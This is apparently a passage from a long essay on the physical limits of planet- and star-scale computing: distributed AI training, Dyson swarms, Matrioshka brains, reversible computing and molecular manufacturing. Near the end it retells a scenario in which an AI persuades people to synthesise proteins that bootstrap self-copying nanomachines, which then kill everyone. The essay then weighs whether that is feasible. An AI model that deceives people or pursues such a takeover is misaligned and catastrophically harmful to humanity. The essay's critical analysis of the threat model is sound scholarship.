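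*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how far this method could scale in a three-month run. It predicts that with H100 chips, efficiency would start to fall at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, around a hundred times the largest run at the time, because the chips would spend more time moving data. Adding chips would still help beyond that point, but only up to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, where delay alone would take up the full three months.

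The second limit follows from Amdahl's law. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that each training step requires 400 matrix multiplications in sequence. Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and three months allows at most 2.2 billion steps. At 4 million tokens (word fragments) per step and 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 4.4 × 10^14 parameters, which takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

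This limit falls with the square of the delay. If each of the 400 multiplications had to wait for a signal to cross the Earth, the limit would be 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth of the computation used in the largest training runs in 2024. If each copy of the model stayed in one place and only the update at the end of each step crossed the planet, the limit would be about 10^29 FLOP.

Different training methods could raise these limits. Processing more data per step reduces the number of steps, but beyond a certain amount the extra data improves each step very little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that efficient training could continue to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP under their most optimistic assumption about this amount. Wider models with fewer layers would also help, if they learned as well as deeper models.

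By 2026, engineers were arranging hardware so that the most time-sensitive signals travelled only short distances. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light a key bottleneck and describes a data centre in Atlanta built with two storeys to shorten the cables. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a cluster that spans several buildings. Each copy of the model stays within one building, and only the exchanges between copies use the longer links.

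Microsoft has also linked the Atlanta site to one in Wisconsin, which GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts roughly 700 miles away. Light in fibre takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel that far. Microsoft presents the sites as one system, but its announcement gives no results from a training run across both. NVIDIA reports training a model with 340 billion parameters across data centres by sending data between sites while the chips continue computing.

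A method called DiLoCo goes further by having each group of chips, called a learner, train its own copy for a number of steps before the copies merge. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) introduces a version in which a central program collects changes from whichever learners are ready and sends back updated parameters, one part of the model at a time. No learner has to wait for the others, but their copies are no longer identical.

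*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four regions of the United States, over 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In tests on Gemma 4 models, average benchmark accuracy was 64.1 per cent with this method and 64.4 per cent with ordinary training. The links between regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At two bytes per parameter, sending the whole model once would take 38 to 96 seconds, while light crosses the country in fibre in about 20 milliseconds. Bandwidth is therefore a much tighter limit at present than the speed of light.

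Separate learners also lose less time to broken chips. If each chip fails once a year on average, a machine with 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. In Google's simulations, a single synchronized system of that size did useful work only 40 per cent of the time, even when it could continue without the failed parts. Dividing the system into 16 separate learners raised this to 86 per cent. The physical experiments used only thousands of chips.

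In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI judges it technically feasible to spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites linked by a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. Intercontinental experiments are much smaller. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports training a model with only 0.6 billion parameters on supercomputers in Finland, the Netherlands and the United States. These results suggest that signal delay would not stop an Earth-sized machine from training a single model, but nobody has published an intercontinental test on a leading model.

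### One mind or many

Signal delay might force a large mind to slow down or split up. Sandberg argues that a mind running as software would have to think more slowly if its parts were too far apart to stay synchronized. A human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, so he estimates that a similar mind at normal speed could span 30,000 kilometres, more than twice the Earth's diameter. At a million times human speed, it would have to fit within 30 metres. The planet could hold a vast number of these faster minds, but a message sent across it would seem to them to take 12 hours.

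Sandberg also suggests a way for a larger mind to stay unified. In the human brain, fast low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems step in when necessary. People often experience an action as a conscious choice even though lower levels began it several hundred milliseconds earlier. People who have lost the main connection between the brain's two halves also still feel like one person. Sandberg conjectures that a much larger mind could have many more levels, with the highest ones running very slowly. The blog post applies the same idea to a civilization of fast minds. The outside world might seem frozen to each member but move at a convenient speed for the civilization as a whole.

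The brain is weak evidence for this conjecture, because its S is only about 1. A feeling of unity does not prove that the parts are working together. Distributed training gives some support, since learners that drift apart can still produce one model. But those learners share an objective, and a central program repeatedly overwrites their differences. A planet-sized agent could work similarly if its parts shared goals and could safely act before consulting one another. It could pursue one plan across the planet, but it could not have a single train of thought that used the whole machine at the speed of a chip.

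The greatest useful size of a computer therefore depends on the task and on how fast the machine has to do it:

| Task | Greatest width allowed by signal delay |
|---|---|
| Dependent steps, one per nanosecond | 30 cm |
| Synchronized human-like mind, a million times human speed | 30 m |
| Synchronized human-like mind, a thousand times human speed | 30 km |
| Synchronized human-like mind, human speed | 30,000 km |
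| Weather simulation, up to 900,000 times real time | at least the size of the Earth |
| Independent searches | no fixed limit |

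## Planet-sized and star-sized designs

In 1999 Sandberg described two computers, one a cold planet-sized machine and the other a swarm of machines around a star. The same year Robert Bradbury, whom Sandberg thanks for comments, proposed several swarms, one inside another. Bradbury thought a planet was the wrong shape for a computer.

### Zeus, a cold planet

Sandberg's planet-sized design, "Zeus", is a nearly solid sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres (about 1.4 times Earth's) and a mass of 10^25 kilograms (1.8 times Earth's). It needs about 2,500 times as much carbon as the Earth contains, so Sandberg suggests taking the carbon from the cores of gas giants or from stars. A shield around the sphere blocks radiation and carries the radiators. Fusion reactors outside the shield supply the power.

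Zeus runs at 4 kelvin, one degree above the 3 kelvin of deep space. The sphere can therefore radiate only

4πr²σ(4⁴ − 3⁴) = 10^10 watts,

less than a fifth of what the world's data centres drew in 2025. At 4 kelvin that pays for 2.6 × 10^32 erasures per second. The sunlight that Earth absorbs would pay for 150,000 times as many at 300 kelvin, even though each one costs 75 times as much energy there. Zeus would also have to stay in the dark. At Earth's distance from the Sun it would intercept 3.5 × 10^17 watts, 35 million times its heat budget. Without a nearly perfect sunshade, it would have to be about 6,000 times as far away.

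Sandberg gives Zeus 5 × 10^37 processing nodes, which is too many to fit. At 2.7 × 10^-11 cubic metres each, they would fill 440,000 spheres the size of Zeus. The 1,350-metre layer of nodes around the wiring has a volume of 1.4 × 10^18 cubic metres, enough for 5 × 10^28 nodes. At one operation per node per picosecond, these would perform 5 × 10^40 operations per second, not the 10^49 that Sandberg quotes. He adds that each node could contain many processors, which might raise his figure by up to twelve orders of magnitude.

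Even the lower rate requires almost perfectly reversible logic, since Zeus can erase only one bit for every 200 million operations. Sandberg counts heat from errors and communication, but not the heat a reversible device releases because it runs fast. Suppose each node is one device that releases 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per operation at a billion operations per second, and proportionally less at lower speeds. To stay within 10^10 watts, every device would have to slow to about 260,000 operations per second, for a combined 10^34. With a trillion such devices in each node, the total within the same power limit would be a million times higher, 10^40, but each device would take about four seconds per operation.

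Communication also uses energy. Sending a bit through a noisy link takes at least kT, where T is the effective temperature of the noise. With 100 links per node and noise at 4 kelvin, 10^10 watts would allow only about 70 bits per second per link, whereas Sandberg considers a million bits per second. He expects the links to have much less noise and to recover most of the energy they carry.

### The crushing limit

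A solid planet cannot grow indefinitely, because its own weight eventually breaks its chemical bonds. Sandberg estimates the breaking pressure by dividing the energy of a carbon–carbon bond by the cube of its length:

6 × 10^-19 J ÷ (1.54 × 10^-10 m)³ = 1.6 × 10^11 pascals.

The pressure at the centre of a uniform sphere of density ρ and radius R is 2πGρ²R²/3. For diamond, this reaches the pressure the material can withstand at a radius of 9,760 kilometres, so Zeus is already close to the limit. A sphere of equally strong material with half the density could have twice the radius and four times the mass, but signals would take longer to cross it.

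This is a rough estimate. Iron at Earth's centre stays solid at more than twice this pressure, but a computer also needs its switches and channels to keep their shape. For larger bodies, Sandberg considers supporting the structure with fast streams of magnetic pellets that circle it in opposite directions, or giving all its parts the same electric charge so that they repel one another. The streams would lose energy as radiation, and the charged parts would attract particles of the opposite charge from space.

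### Uranos, a swarm around a star

Sandberg's "Uranos" is a Dyson sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun. It consists of separate orbiting objects, from solar collectors hundreds of kilometres wide to microscopic repair machines. The sphere works at 395 kelvin and turns about 30 per cent of the sunlight into usable power. Sandberg allows it about 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms of matter, which is everything in the solar system outside the Sun except hydrogen and helium.

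His figures for Uranos have the same problem as those for Zeus. The table shows values for both designs recalculated from his node volume, his density for molecular memory (5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre) and the density of diamond. It also lists the power of Uranos as 1.2 × 10^26 watts, which is 30 per cent of the Sun's output, instead of his figure of 3 × 10^25 watts.

| | Zeus, as published | Zeus, recalculated | Uranos, as published | Uranos, recalculated |
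|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 5 × 10^37 | 5 × 10^28 | 10^39 | 2 × 10^33 |
| Operations per second | 10^49 | 5 × 10^40 | 10^51 | 2 × 10^45 |
| Bits of memory | 10^47 | 7 × 10^45 | 10^52 | 2 × 10^50 |
| Erasures per second | 2.6 × 10^32 | 2.6 × 10^32 | 7.9 × 10^45 | 3 × 10^46 |

Uranos has about 16 times the mass of Zeus but can erase roughly 10^14 times as many bits. It could perform more than ten erasures for every operation in the table, so it could use ordinary logic if its gates came close to Landauer's minimum. Sandberg suggests combining the two designs, with the swarm processing data and cold planets outside it storing the results.

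### Matrioshka brains

Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, called planet-sized computers obsolete. He argued that an object the size of Jupiter would melt if it used all of a star's power, and that pumping coolant through it would waste most of the energy. A sphere of Jupiter's size would need a surface temperature of about 18,000 kelvin, three times the Sun's, to radiate the Sun's whole output.

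His alternative was the Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls. The innermost shell of machines collects starlight and converts part of it into electricity for computing. All the collected energy ends up as heat, which the shell radiates outward at a lower temperature than the starlight. A second, larger shell runs on this heat in the same way and radiates it at a still lower temperature. According to *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a message from December 1999, each step outward takes more radiator material, and the last shell radiates at about the temperature of deep space. The shells would use different materials, including titanium carbide, diamond, silicon and superconductors. Each shell would orbit as close to the star as it could without overheating, to keep signal delays short.

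In *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), Bradbury also describes versions that run on power beamed from other stars or on their own fusion or antimatter reactors. The matter and energy of a single solar system limit the early stages. Gurses reports Bradbury's estimate of 10^42 operations per second, from 10^26 watts at 10^-16 joules per operation. The energy per operation comes from Drexler's mechanical computer design and is about 35,000 times Landauer's minimum at 300 kelvin, which is why the total is far below the number of bits Uranos could erase with similar power.

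Bradbury claimed that such a machine would have 10^15 to 10^16 times the thought capacity of all humanity. For a machine performing 10^42 operations per second and a population of six billion, that implies about 10^16 to 10^17 operations per second for each human brain. In *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail* (1999), he called his paper a collection of notes and agreed that making the machine larger brings diminishing returns.

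### What nesting gains

Bradbury expected a single shell to use about 30 per cent of a star's power and a nested set to use 80 to 90 per cent. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, examined this claim by tracking entropy as well as energy. A shell has to radiate as much energy as it receives, or it would keep heating up. Its outgoing radiation is cooler than the incoming radiation and so carries more entropy. The difference in entropy is the amount that the computer can create by erasing bits.

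Radiation of power L and temperature T carries entropy at the rate 4L/3T. (The factor of 4/3 appears because light exerts pressure.) If the star's surface has temperature T* and the shell has temperature T, the greatest number of erasures per second is

r = (4L/(3k ln 2)) × (1/T − 1/T*).

With two shells, the inner one, at temperature T₁, contributes 1/T₁ − 1/T* to the last bracket, and the outer one, at T₂, contributes 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The sum is 1/T₂ − 1/T*, which is what the outer shell would achieve alone. Since every shell also needs machinery to steer it and collect energy, Wright concludes that a single outer shell is better.

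Nesting shells works less well when the heat engines are imperfect. For engines that take in and give off heat at a finite rate, Wright uses a standard formula that gives an efficiency of 1 − √(T₂/T₁) instead of the ideal 1 − T₂/T₁. Under this formula, a pair of shells at 1,000 and 300 kelvin around a 6,000-kelvin star erases 19 per cent fewer bits than the 300-kelvin shell alone.

Wright's result assumes that each erasure uses only Landauer's minimum energy, which decreases as temperature drops. Today's chips and the machine in Bradbury's estimate use far more energy, and the amount hardly depends on temperature. For computers like these, only the amount of usable power matters, and each shell can reuse most of the same energy. Wright calculates that five shells between 1,000 and 10 kelvin could together supply 3.56 times the star's output, whereas a single shell can never supply more than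 that output. Nesting would therefore help Bradbury's machine, but the advantage would disappear as its energy use approached Landauer's minimum.

The outer shells would also be extremely thin. The table gives the radius of each of Wright's five shells around the Sun in astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). It also gives the mass per square metre each shell would have if it alone used all 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms of Sandberg's matter.

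| Shell temperature | Radius | Power supplied, as a share of the star's output | Mass per square metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.16 AU | 83% | 25 tonnes |
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | 70% | 200 kg |
| 100 K | 16 AU | 67% | 2.5 kg |
| 30 K | 170 AU | 70% | 20 g |
| 10 K | 1,600 AU | 67% | 0.25 g |

The first three shells would supply 2.2 times the star's output. Bradbury's 30 per cent for a single shell also reflects technology rather than a physical limit. In Wright's ideal case, one shell near Earth's orbit turns about 95 per cent of the starlight into usable power, so better converters could do the job of Bradbury's extra shells.

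Wright's ideal case depends on optical circulators, devices that send light onward without letting it return the way it came. They stop a shell's heat from flowing back towards the star. He uses them to show that the limit is physically possible, not as a practical design.

### Small and hot, or large and cold

Wright finds that a builder with little matter should put it close to the star. A collector there receives more light per square metre, which more than makes up for the extra energy each erasure needs at a higher temperature. For a single satellite that supplies power, the best distance from the star's centre is about 1.6 times the star's radius. A satellite that close to the Sun would be at about 4,600 kelvin, so in practice the melting point of its parts would limit how close it could go. If the parts survive 1,000 kelvin, moving a square metre of computer from Earth's orbit to 0.16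 AU gives it 42 times the power and about 15 times as many erasures per second.

Once the swarm captures most of the starlight, extra matter can only make it larger and colder. The number of erasures then grows as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the mass gives 19 per cent more computing. Satellites in random orbits would also shade one another. Wright finds that the best orbits for computation are at about 70 per cent of the radius of a complete shell with the same area, where the satellites would catch roughly 87 per cent of the light. He expects little further gain per gram once a swarm uses about 10 per cent of a star's light.

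Sandberg reached what looks like the opposite answer. He calculated that the best shell around the Sun would have a temperature of 6 kelvin, twice that of deep space, and a radius of 6.8 × 10^14 metres, or about 4,500 AU. Light would take 26 days to reach it from the Sun. By his formula it could erase about 3.5 × 10^48 bits per second. (He gives 1.2 × 10^50, apparently another slip.)

The two answers differ because Sandberg holds the star's output fixed and treats matter as unlimited, whereas Wright holds the amount of matter fixed. With unlimited matter, Wright's formula also favours a large, cold shell, but it gives no best size because he leaves out the radiation of deep space. Sandberg includes this radiation, which stops a shell from usefully cooling much further. Gurses calculates that a sphere radiating 10^26 watts at 3 kelvin would need a radius of 2.3 × 10^15 metres, about a quarter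 of a light-year.

A builder would have limited matter, so Wright's case is more realistic. Spread over Sandberg's best shell, all 1.7 × 10^26 kilograms would form a film about eight nanometres thick if it were as dense as diamond. The film would have 20 million times the area of a shell at Earth's distance, but by the fourth-root rule it would erase only 67 times as many bits. Sandberg calls this shell far too large to be practical.

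### Laughlin and Adams on the energy shortage

The astronomers Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams, with Darryl Seligman and Khaya Klanot, asked when a growing civilization would need computers on this scale. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) describes their working paper, which Laughlin intended as a basis for discussion. They estimated that artificial computing used power equal to two ten-millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth, and that if its growth continued, it would need the equivalent of all that sunlight, about 10^17 watts, in roughly a century. They also projected a similar shortage of data storage.

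For computing to use all the sunlight within a century, its power use would have to grow by about 17 per cent every year. *Bit operations*, a later post on Laughlin's website, gives figures that suggest how this could happen. Over twenty years, supercomputers became about 1,000 times as efficient and the top ten became almost 10,000 times as fast, so the top ten's power use grew almost tenfold. If all computing followed the same trends, its efficiency would reach the limit set by Landauer's minimum in about fifty years. Power use would then have to grow as fast as computing, and the shortage would arrive about twenty years later. Supercomputers are a small and unusual part of all computing, so this is only a rough check, but it gives a date similar to the working paper's.

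Laughlin and Adams argue that, unless practical reversible computers arrive first, the economy can avoid the shortage only if it stops depending on ever more computing or stops growing exponentially. They also argue that AI could set off runaway technological growth only if it surpassed human intelligence before the shortage began. Since the shortage is most of a century away, this condition would rule out only the slowest forecasts of AI progress.

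Their paper compares computers with living things by counting the copying of DNA as computation. By this measure, Earth's living things perform about a million times as much computation as its machines and use about a tenth as much energy per bit.

One proposal for a far more advanced civilization is to build computers in the wind of a dying star. Late in life, stars like the Sun swell, cool and shed carbon-rich dust. Tiny devices assembled from this dust would communicate by radio and drift outward with the wind. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives the best size for the cloud of devices as 220 AU, with a temperature of 150 to 200 kelvin and a mass of about one Earth. The maximum rate is 3 × 10^50 bits per second.

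This maximum is close to Landauer's limit. A sphere with a radius of 220 AU at 150 kelvin radiates 4 × 10^29 watts, about a thousand times the Sun's output and enough for 2.7 × 10^50 erasures per second. Real devices would do far less. The wind would carry the machine away, so its owners would have to rebuild it every 300 years, and the star would stay in this phase for only about 10,000 years. The Sun will not reach this phase for billions of years, so the proposal would not help with a shortage on Earth.

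### Waiting for a colder universe

Erasing a bit takes less energy in colder surroundings, and the universe is cooling as it expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced civilizations may therefore be saving their energy for later. They call this aestivation, the term for animals sleeping through hot summers, and offer it as a reason we see no aliens.

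In an accelerating universe, the temperature of empty space eventually levels off at a few times 10^-30 kelvin. At the present rate of acceleration, this would take around a trillion years. A joule saved until then would allow about 10^30 times as many bit erasures as it would today. Sandberg and his co-authors argue that even a civilization with reversible computers would have to erase bits to correct errors and create new memory.

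Charles Bennett, who developed reversible computing, and his coauthors Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel object in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019) that the proposal assumes a computer can get rid of entropy only by heating empty space. Today's universe is full of matter that is far from equilibrium and could absorb the entropy instead, at a rate of one bit for each bit erased. This rate does not depend on temperature, so waiting does not improve it.

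Suppose a mole of gas slowly pushes a piston until its volume doubles, while its temperature T stays constant. The gas does NkT ln 2 of work, where N is the number of molecules, 6 × 10^23, and k is Boltzmann's constant, and it absorbs the same amount of heat. Erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of work and releases that energy as heat, so the expanding gas can power N erasures and absorb all the heat they release. The work available and the minimum work per bit are both proportional to temperature, so the gas can support 6 × 10^23 erasures whether it is at 300 kelvin or 3.

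Bennett, Hanson and Riedel accept that waiting would be beneficial in an expanding universe where nearly everything had reached equilibrium, although our universe is far from that condition. They point out that waiting in such a universe would benefit any activity that uses up order, not just computing.

The universe already contains places much colder than empty space. In 1999 Sandberg reported Wei Dai's suggestion that computers could use black holes as heat sinks. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-8 kelvin, so a civilization could erase some 50 million times as many bits per joule of waste heat by dropping the heat into it as by radiating it at 3 kelvin. That gain is far short of a factor of 10^30, but it does not require a trillion-year wait, during which the stars would burn most of the fuel that the civilization hoped to save.

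## Molecular manufacturing and the speed of conversion

Turning a planet's rock into computers would require a machine that could precisely rearrange vast numbers of atoms. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a technology for doing this, called molecular manufacturing, but nobody has built it. Physics may permit it even if an AI could not develop it quickly. Even a working factory would need thousands of years to convert the Earth's crust, because it would run short of energy long before it ran short of rock.

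### Drexler's proposal

Chemists usually mix ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. Drexler proposed holding a reactive molecule on the tip of a tool and pressing it against one chosen spot on a workpiece, so that it could react only there. The machinery would work in a vacuum to keep stray molecules out. Rotors with pockets that fit a single kind of molecule would pick out the raw materials, and belts would carry them past rows of tools, each repeating one reaction. Later stages would join small parts into larger ones, up to products a person could hold. Such a factory could also make the parts of another factory.

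The tools have to be stiff because heat makes them vibrate. An arm with stiffness s strays from its position by about √(kT/s). At 300 kelvin, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond, so it can target one atom rather than its neighbour. An arm a hundred times softer strays by 0.2 nanometres and would often hit the wrong atom. Drexler's designs therefore use diamond-like materials.

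Small machines also work fast, because their parts travel short distances. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, describes a 4-million-atom arm designed by Drexler. Its tip moves at only a centimetre per second but completes a 10-nanometre stroke in a microsecond, so the arm could place a million molecules per second. Drexler calculated that a complete manufacturing system could produce its own mass in about 1,000 seconds.

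In Drexler's design for a mechanical computer, sliding rods act as switches by blocking or releasing one another. He estimated that a processor with about a million of these switches would fit into a cube 400 nanometres wide, carry out a billion instructions per second and use 60 billionths of a watt. Each instruction would take 6 × 10^-17 joules, enough to erase about 21,000 bits at Landauer's minimum. A solid cubic centimetre of these processors would release almost a megawatt of heat, so a builder would have to spread them out to cool them. But the processors needed to use all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs would take only enough matter to fill a cube 50 metres wide.

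The factory would need purified ingredients. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* lists simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas, propane or acetylene, along with electricity and cooling. A desktop factory that runs on acetylene cannot process rock, so converting a planet would require other machines to mine the rock, separate it into elements and turn these into something the factory could use.

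### The case from biology

Cells already build things with molecular machines and copy themselves. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins about 20 amino acids per second in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. According to Freitas, the fastest bacteria copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes. He estimates that a basic free-standing assembler, with two of Drexler's arms and a small computer, would need about 70 million atoms, which is close to the mass of the smallest living cells. He puts its minimum copying time at about 100 seconds, roughly ten times faster than the fastest bacteria.

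Biology therefore proves that molecular machines can copy themselves, and it makes Drexler's speeds more plausible. It is weaker evidence for his particular machines, because cells work in water with soft parts and rely on random motion to bring molecules together. A ribosome also makes about one mistake in 10,000. At that rate, an assembler making 70 million placements would leave 7,000 errors in every copy. Cells tolerate such errors because they can destroy faulty proteins and make new ones, but a rigid machine with an atom out of place might jam.

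Living things also cannot turn arbitrary matter into arbitrary products. The fastest-growing bacteria digest only certain materials, and only at suitable temperatures and acidities.

### Smalley's objections

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that Drexler's assemblers could never work, for two main reasons. He said that controlling a reaction means controlling every atom near it, perhaps a dozen, and that the necessary "fingers" would not fit into a space about a nanometre wide. He also said that the fingers would stick to the atoms they carried and be unable to release them.

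Drexler replied to Smalley that he had never proposed a separate finger for every atom. In his designs, one tool holds one reactive molecule, and the surrounding structure keeps everything else in place. A tool can release an atom that binds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool. Ribosomes already assemble molecules to order without such fingers, which would be impossible if Smalley's argument were correct.

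Smalley also calculated that one assembler placing a billion atoms per second would take 19 million years to make a mole of product (6 × 10^23 atoms, or 12 grams of carbon). The arithmetic is right, which is why the proposal depends on assemblers or factories that copy themselves. After 60 doublings, one assembler would have become 10^18 assemblers, which together could make a mole in less than a millisecond if energy and materials arrived fast enough.

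*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) continued the two men's argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley now argued that precise chemistry requires something like an enzyme, a large molecule that holds the ingredients in the right positions and helps them react. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, took this as a concession that assemblers could work without magic fingers. But Smalley added that enzymes need water, so machines that used them could make only the kinds of things that living organisms make, not steel or silicon crystals.

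Drexler replied that his machines would not use enzymes. Conveyors would deliver the ingredients, and rigid tools would position them in a vacuum. In a 2004 letter in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he said that none of the scientists who sided with Smalley had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemistry needs water. That claim about water is too strong, since some enzymes work in organic solvents with only traces of it.

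Smalley's last argument was that pushing two molecules together does not determine how they react. A reaction follows a particular path, in which many atoms move at once, and a poorly controlled push may produce the wrong product. Positioned chemistry may still be possible, but every reaction needs its own demonstration. Drexler had calculations for a range of reactions, but no laboratory had shown that a set of tools could build a useful machine part, let alone more tools.

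*A Matter of Size*, a 2006 review by the US National Research Council, neither endorsed nor rejected the idea of molecular manufacturing. It concluded that theorists could calculate what such systems might do, but that nobody could reliably predict which reactions they could carry out, how fast and efficiently they would work, or how often they would fail. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

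### What laboratories have built

Researchers can move single atoms with a scanning probe, a needle whose tip ends in one or a few atoms. In 1989 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on cold nickel. Xenon binds weakly to nickel, so they could slide the atoms into place without breaking strong bonds. In 2003 a group in Japan broke and formed strong bonds by using mechanical force alone to pull a silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. In 2016 a group in Delft stored a kilobyte by arranging chlorine atoms on copper.

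In 2025 a team at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported a further step towards Drexler's idea. They reversed the usual arrangement by attaching specially designed molecules to a silicon surface and bringing the probe to them. The molecules repeatedly pulled single hydrogen atoms off the probe's tip. This is a positioned chemical reaction with a known tool, but a factory would need many different reactions in a long sequence, each leaving the tool ready for the next.

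In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group in New York built a tiny assembly line from DNA. A DNA "walker" passed three stations, each of which either gave it a gold particle or held the particle back, so the line could make eight different products. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester built a small molecule that travels along a track and joins three amino acids in order. It takes about 12 hours to add each amino acid, so a ribosome is nearly a million times faster.

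AI has helped most with proteins. David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins and predicting their shapes. In 2025 Baker's laboratory reported using AI tools to design enzymes from scratch for a reaction with several steps. Later that year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used an AI model to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs and obtained 16 working viruses. But viruses rely on the machinery of a living cell to copy themselves, so the AI didn't have to design that machinery.

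These results are a long way from a general-purpose factory. The Delft memory has about 8,000 bits on a flat surface, whereas one of Drexler's arms has 4 million atoms in three dimensions, and a factory would need many arms. No laboratory has made an artificial molecular machine that can build a copy of itself from simple ingredients. The fastest progress is in proteins and genomes, where AI designs parts for existing biological systems.

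### Could a superintelligence develop it quickly?

Yudkowsky has described a scenario in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins and persuades somebody to mix the products. The proteins form a simple factory, which builds better machinery. In the passage that *Grey Goo is Unlikely* quotes, this machinery then makes "diamondoid bacteria", which copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. They spread around the world, enter people's blood and kill everyone at a set time. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" seems to date from a Twitter post of September 2021, according to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*.

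titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, examined whether this could happen. titotal is a computational physicist who works on simulations at this scale, and consulted Philip Moriarty, who had led experiments on positioned chemistry. The research had stalled without building anything from diamond, and titotal doubted that an AI could develop the technology in a short time. Accurate simulations of reactions take a great deal of computing, and researchers still have to check them in the laboratory.

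Some critics answered that this missed the point, since a superintelligence could choose another method. In the discussion at *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal replied that the post investigated only one proposed method and never claimed to refute AI risk as a whole. Others argued that materials stronger than those in cells clearly exist, so designers could build something tougher than bacteria, perhaps by combining rigid parts with biology's soft, water-based methods.

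The first reply is reasonable if the question is whether AI could kill people, but it does not address planetary conversion, which needs machines that can multiply and process rock, whatever they are made of. The argument from stronger materials suggests that better machines are possible, but it is little evidence of how long they would take to invent.

How long molecular manufacturing would take to develop depends mainly on experiments. If it required 1,000 week-long experiments, each needing the result of the one before, they would take 19 years, however fast the AI could think. If simulations could replace 99 per cent of them, the remaining ten would take ten weeks. An AI far better at chemistry than people could presumably replace many experiments and run others in parallel, but nobody knows whether it could replace closer to 50 per cent or 99 per cent. Confident predictions that development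 would take only weeks, or that it would never happen, therefore have little support.

### From one gram to the Earth's crust

Machines that copy themselves could grow from a small mass to a very large one in few doublings, since one gram becomes 2^n grams after n doublings. The table gives the number of doublings needed to reach several masses, and the time they would take if nothing slowed them down. The shorter time is based on Drexler's figure of 1,000 seconds per doubling.

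| Final mass | Doublings from 1 gram | At 1,000 seconds each | At 2 weeks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's processors using all absorbed sunlight, 450,000 tonnes | 39 | 11 hours | 1.5 years |
| Larger devices using all absorbed sunlight, 1.9 billion tonnes | 51 | 14 hours | 2 years |
| Earth's crust, 2.8 × 10^22 kg | 85 | 1 day | 3 years |
| Whole Earth, 6.0 × 10^24 kg | 92 | 1.1 days | 3.5 years |

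Nearly all of the growth comes at the end. After 42 doublings, half the number needed to convert the crust, the machines would weigh 4.4 million tonnes, less than a trillionth of their target mass. The last ten doublings would produce 99.9 per cent of the mass, but physical limits prevent them from happening on schedule.

The first obstacle is energy. Freitas reports Drexler's estimate that ordinary molecular manufacturing would release about 100 megajoules of heat for each kilogram of product. At that rate, converting the second half of the crust in a final doubling of 1,000 seconds would take 1.4 × 10^27 watts, nearly four times the output of the Sun. Rock cannot supply this power, because its natural radioactivity releases less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while designs for nanomachines need at least 100,000 watts in the same volume.

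On absorbed sunlight alone, the machines could keep doubling every 1,000 seconds for 14 hours, until they weighed about 1.7 billion tonnes. After that, they could add only 1.2 million tonnes per second, however many there were. Converting the whole crust at that rate would take 740,000 years. Fusion could supply more power, but the planet would still have to lose the heat. Even with the surface at 1,000 kelvin, the conversion would take about 3,100 years.

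Sunlight also limits how thick a fast replicator can be. A square metre of the Earth absorbs 238 watts on average, so in 1,000 seconds it collects enough energy to make 2.4 grams of product, which as diamond would form a film 0.7 micrometres thick. A thicker machine would take longer to copy itself. Freitas reached a similar result for airborne, solar-powered replicators, which he calls "gray dust". He estimated that machines 0.1 micrometres across would copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds, and machines 1 micrometre across in about 10,000 seconds. He thought building them from only the four elements in Yudkowsky's scenario would be very difficult, though possible in theory.

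Drexler thought that nearly reversible reactions might reduce the heat to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, a thousandth of the usual figure. Making pure silicon or metal from rock takes far more energy. Splitting quartz, for example, requires 150 times that much even in a perfect process. A low-energy factory would have to turn rock into other oxides instead.

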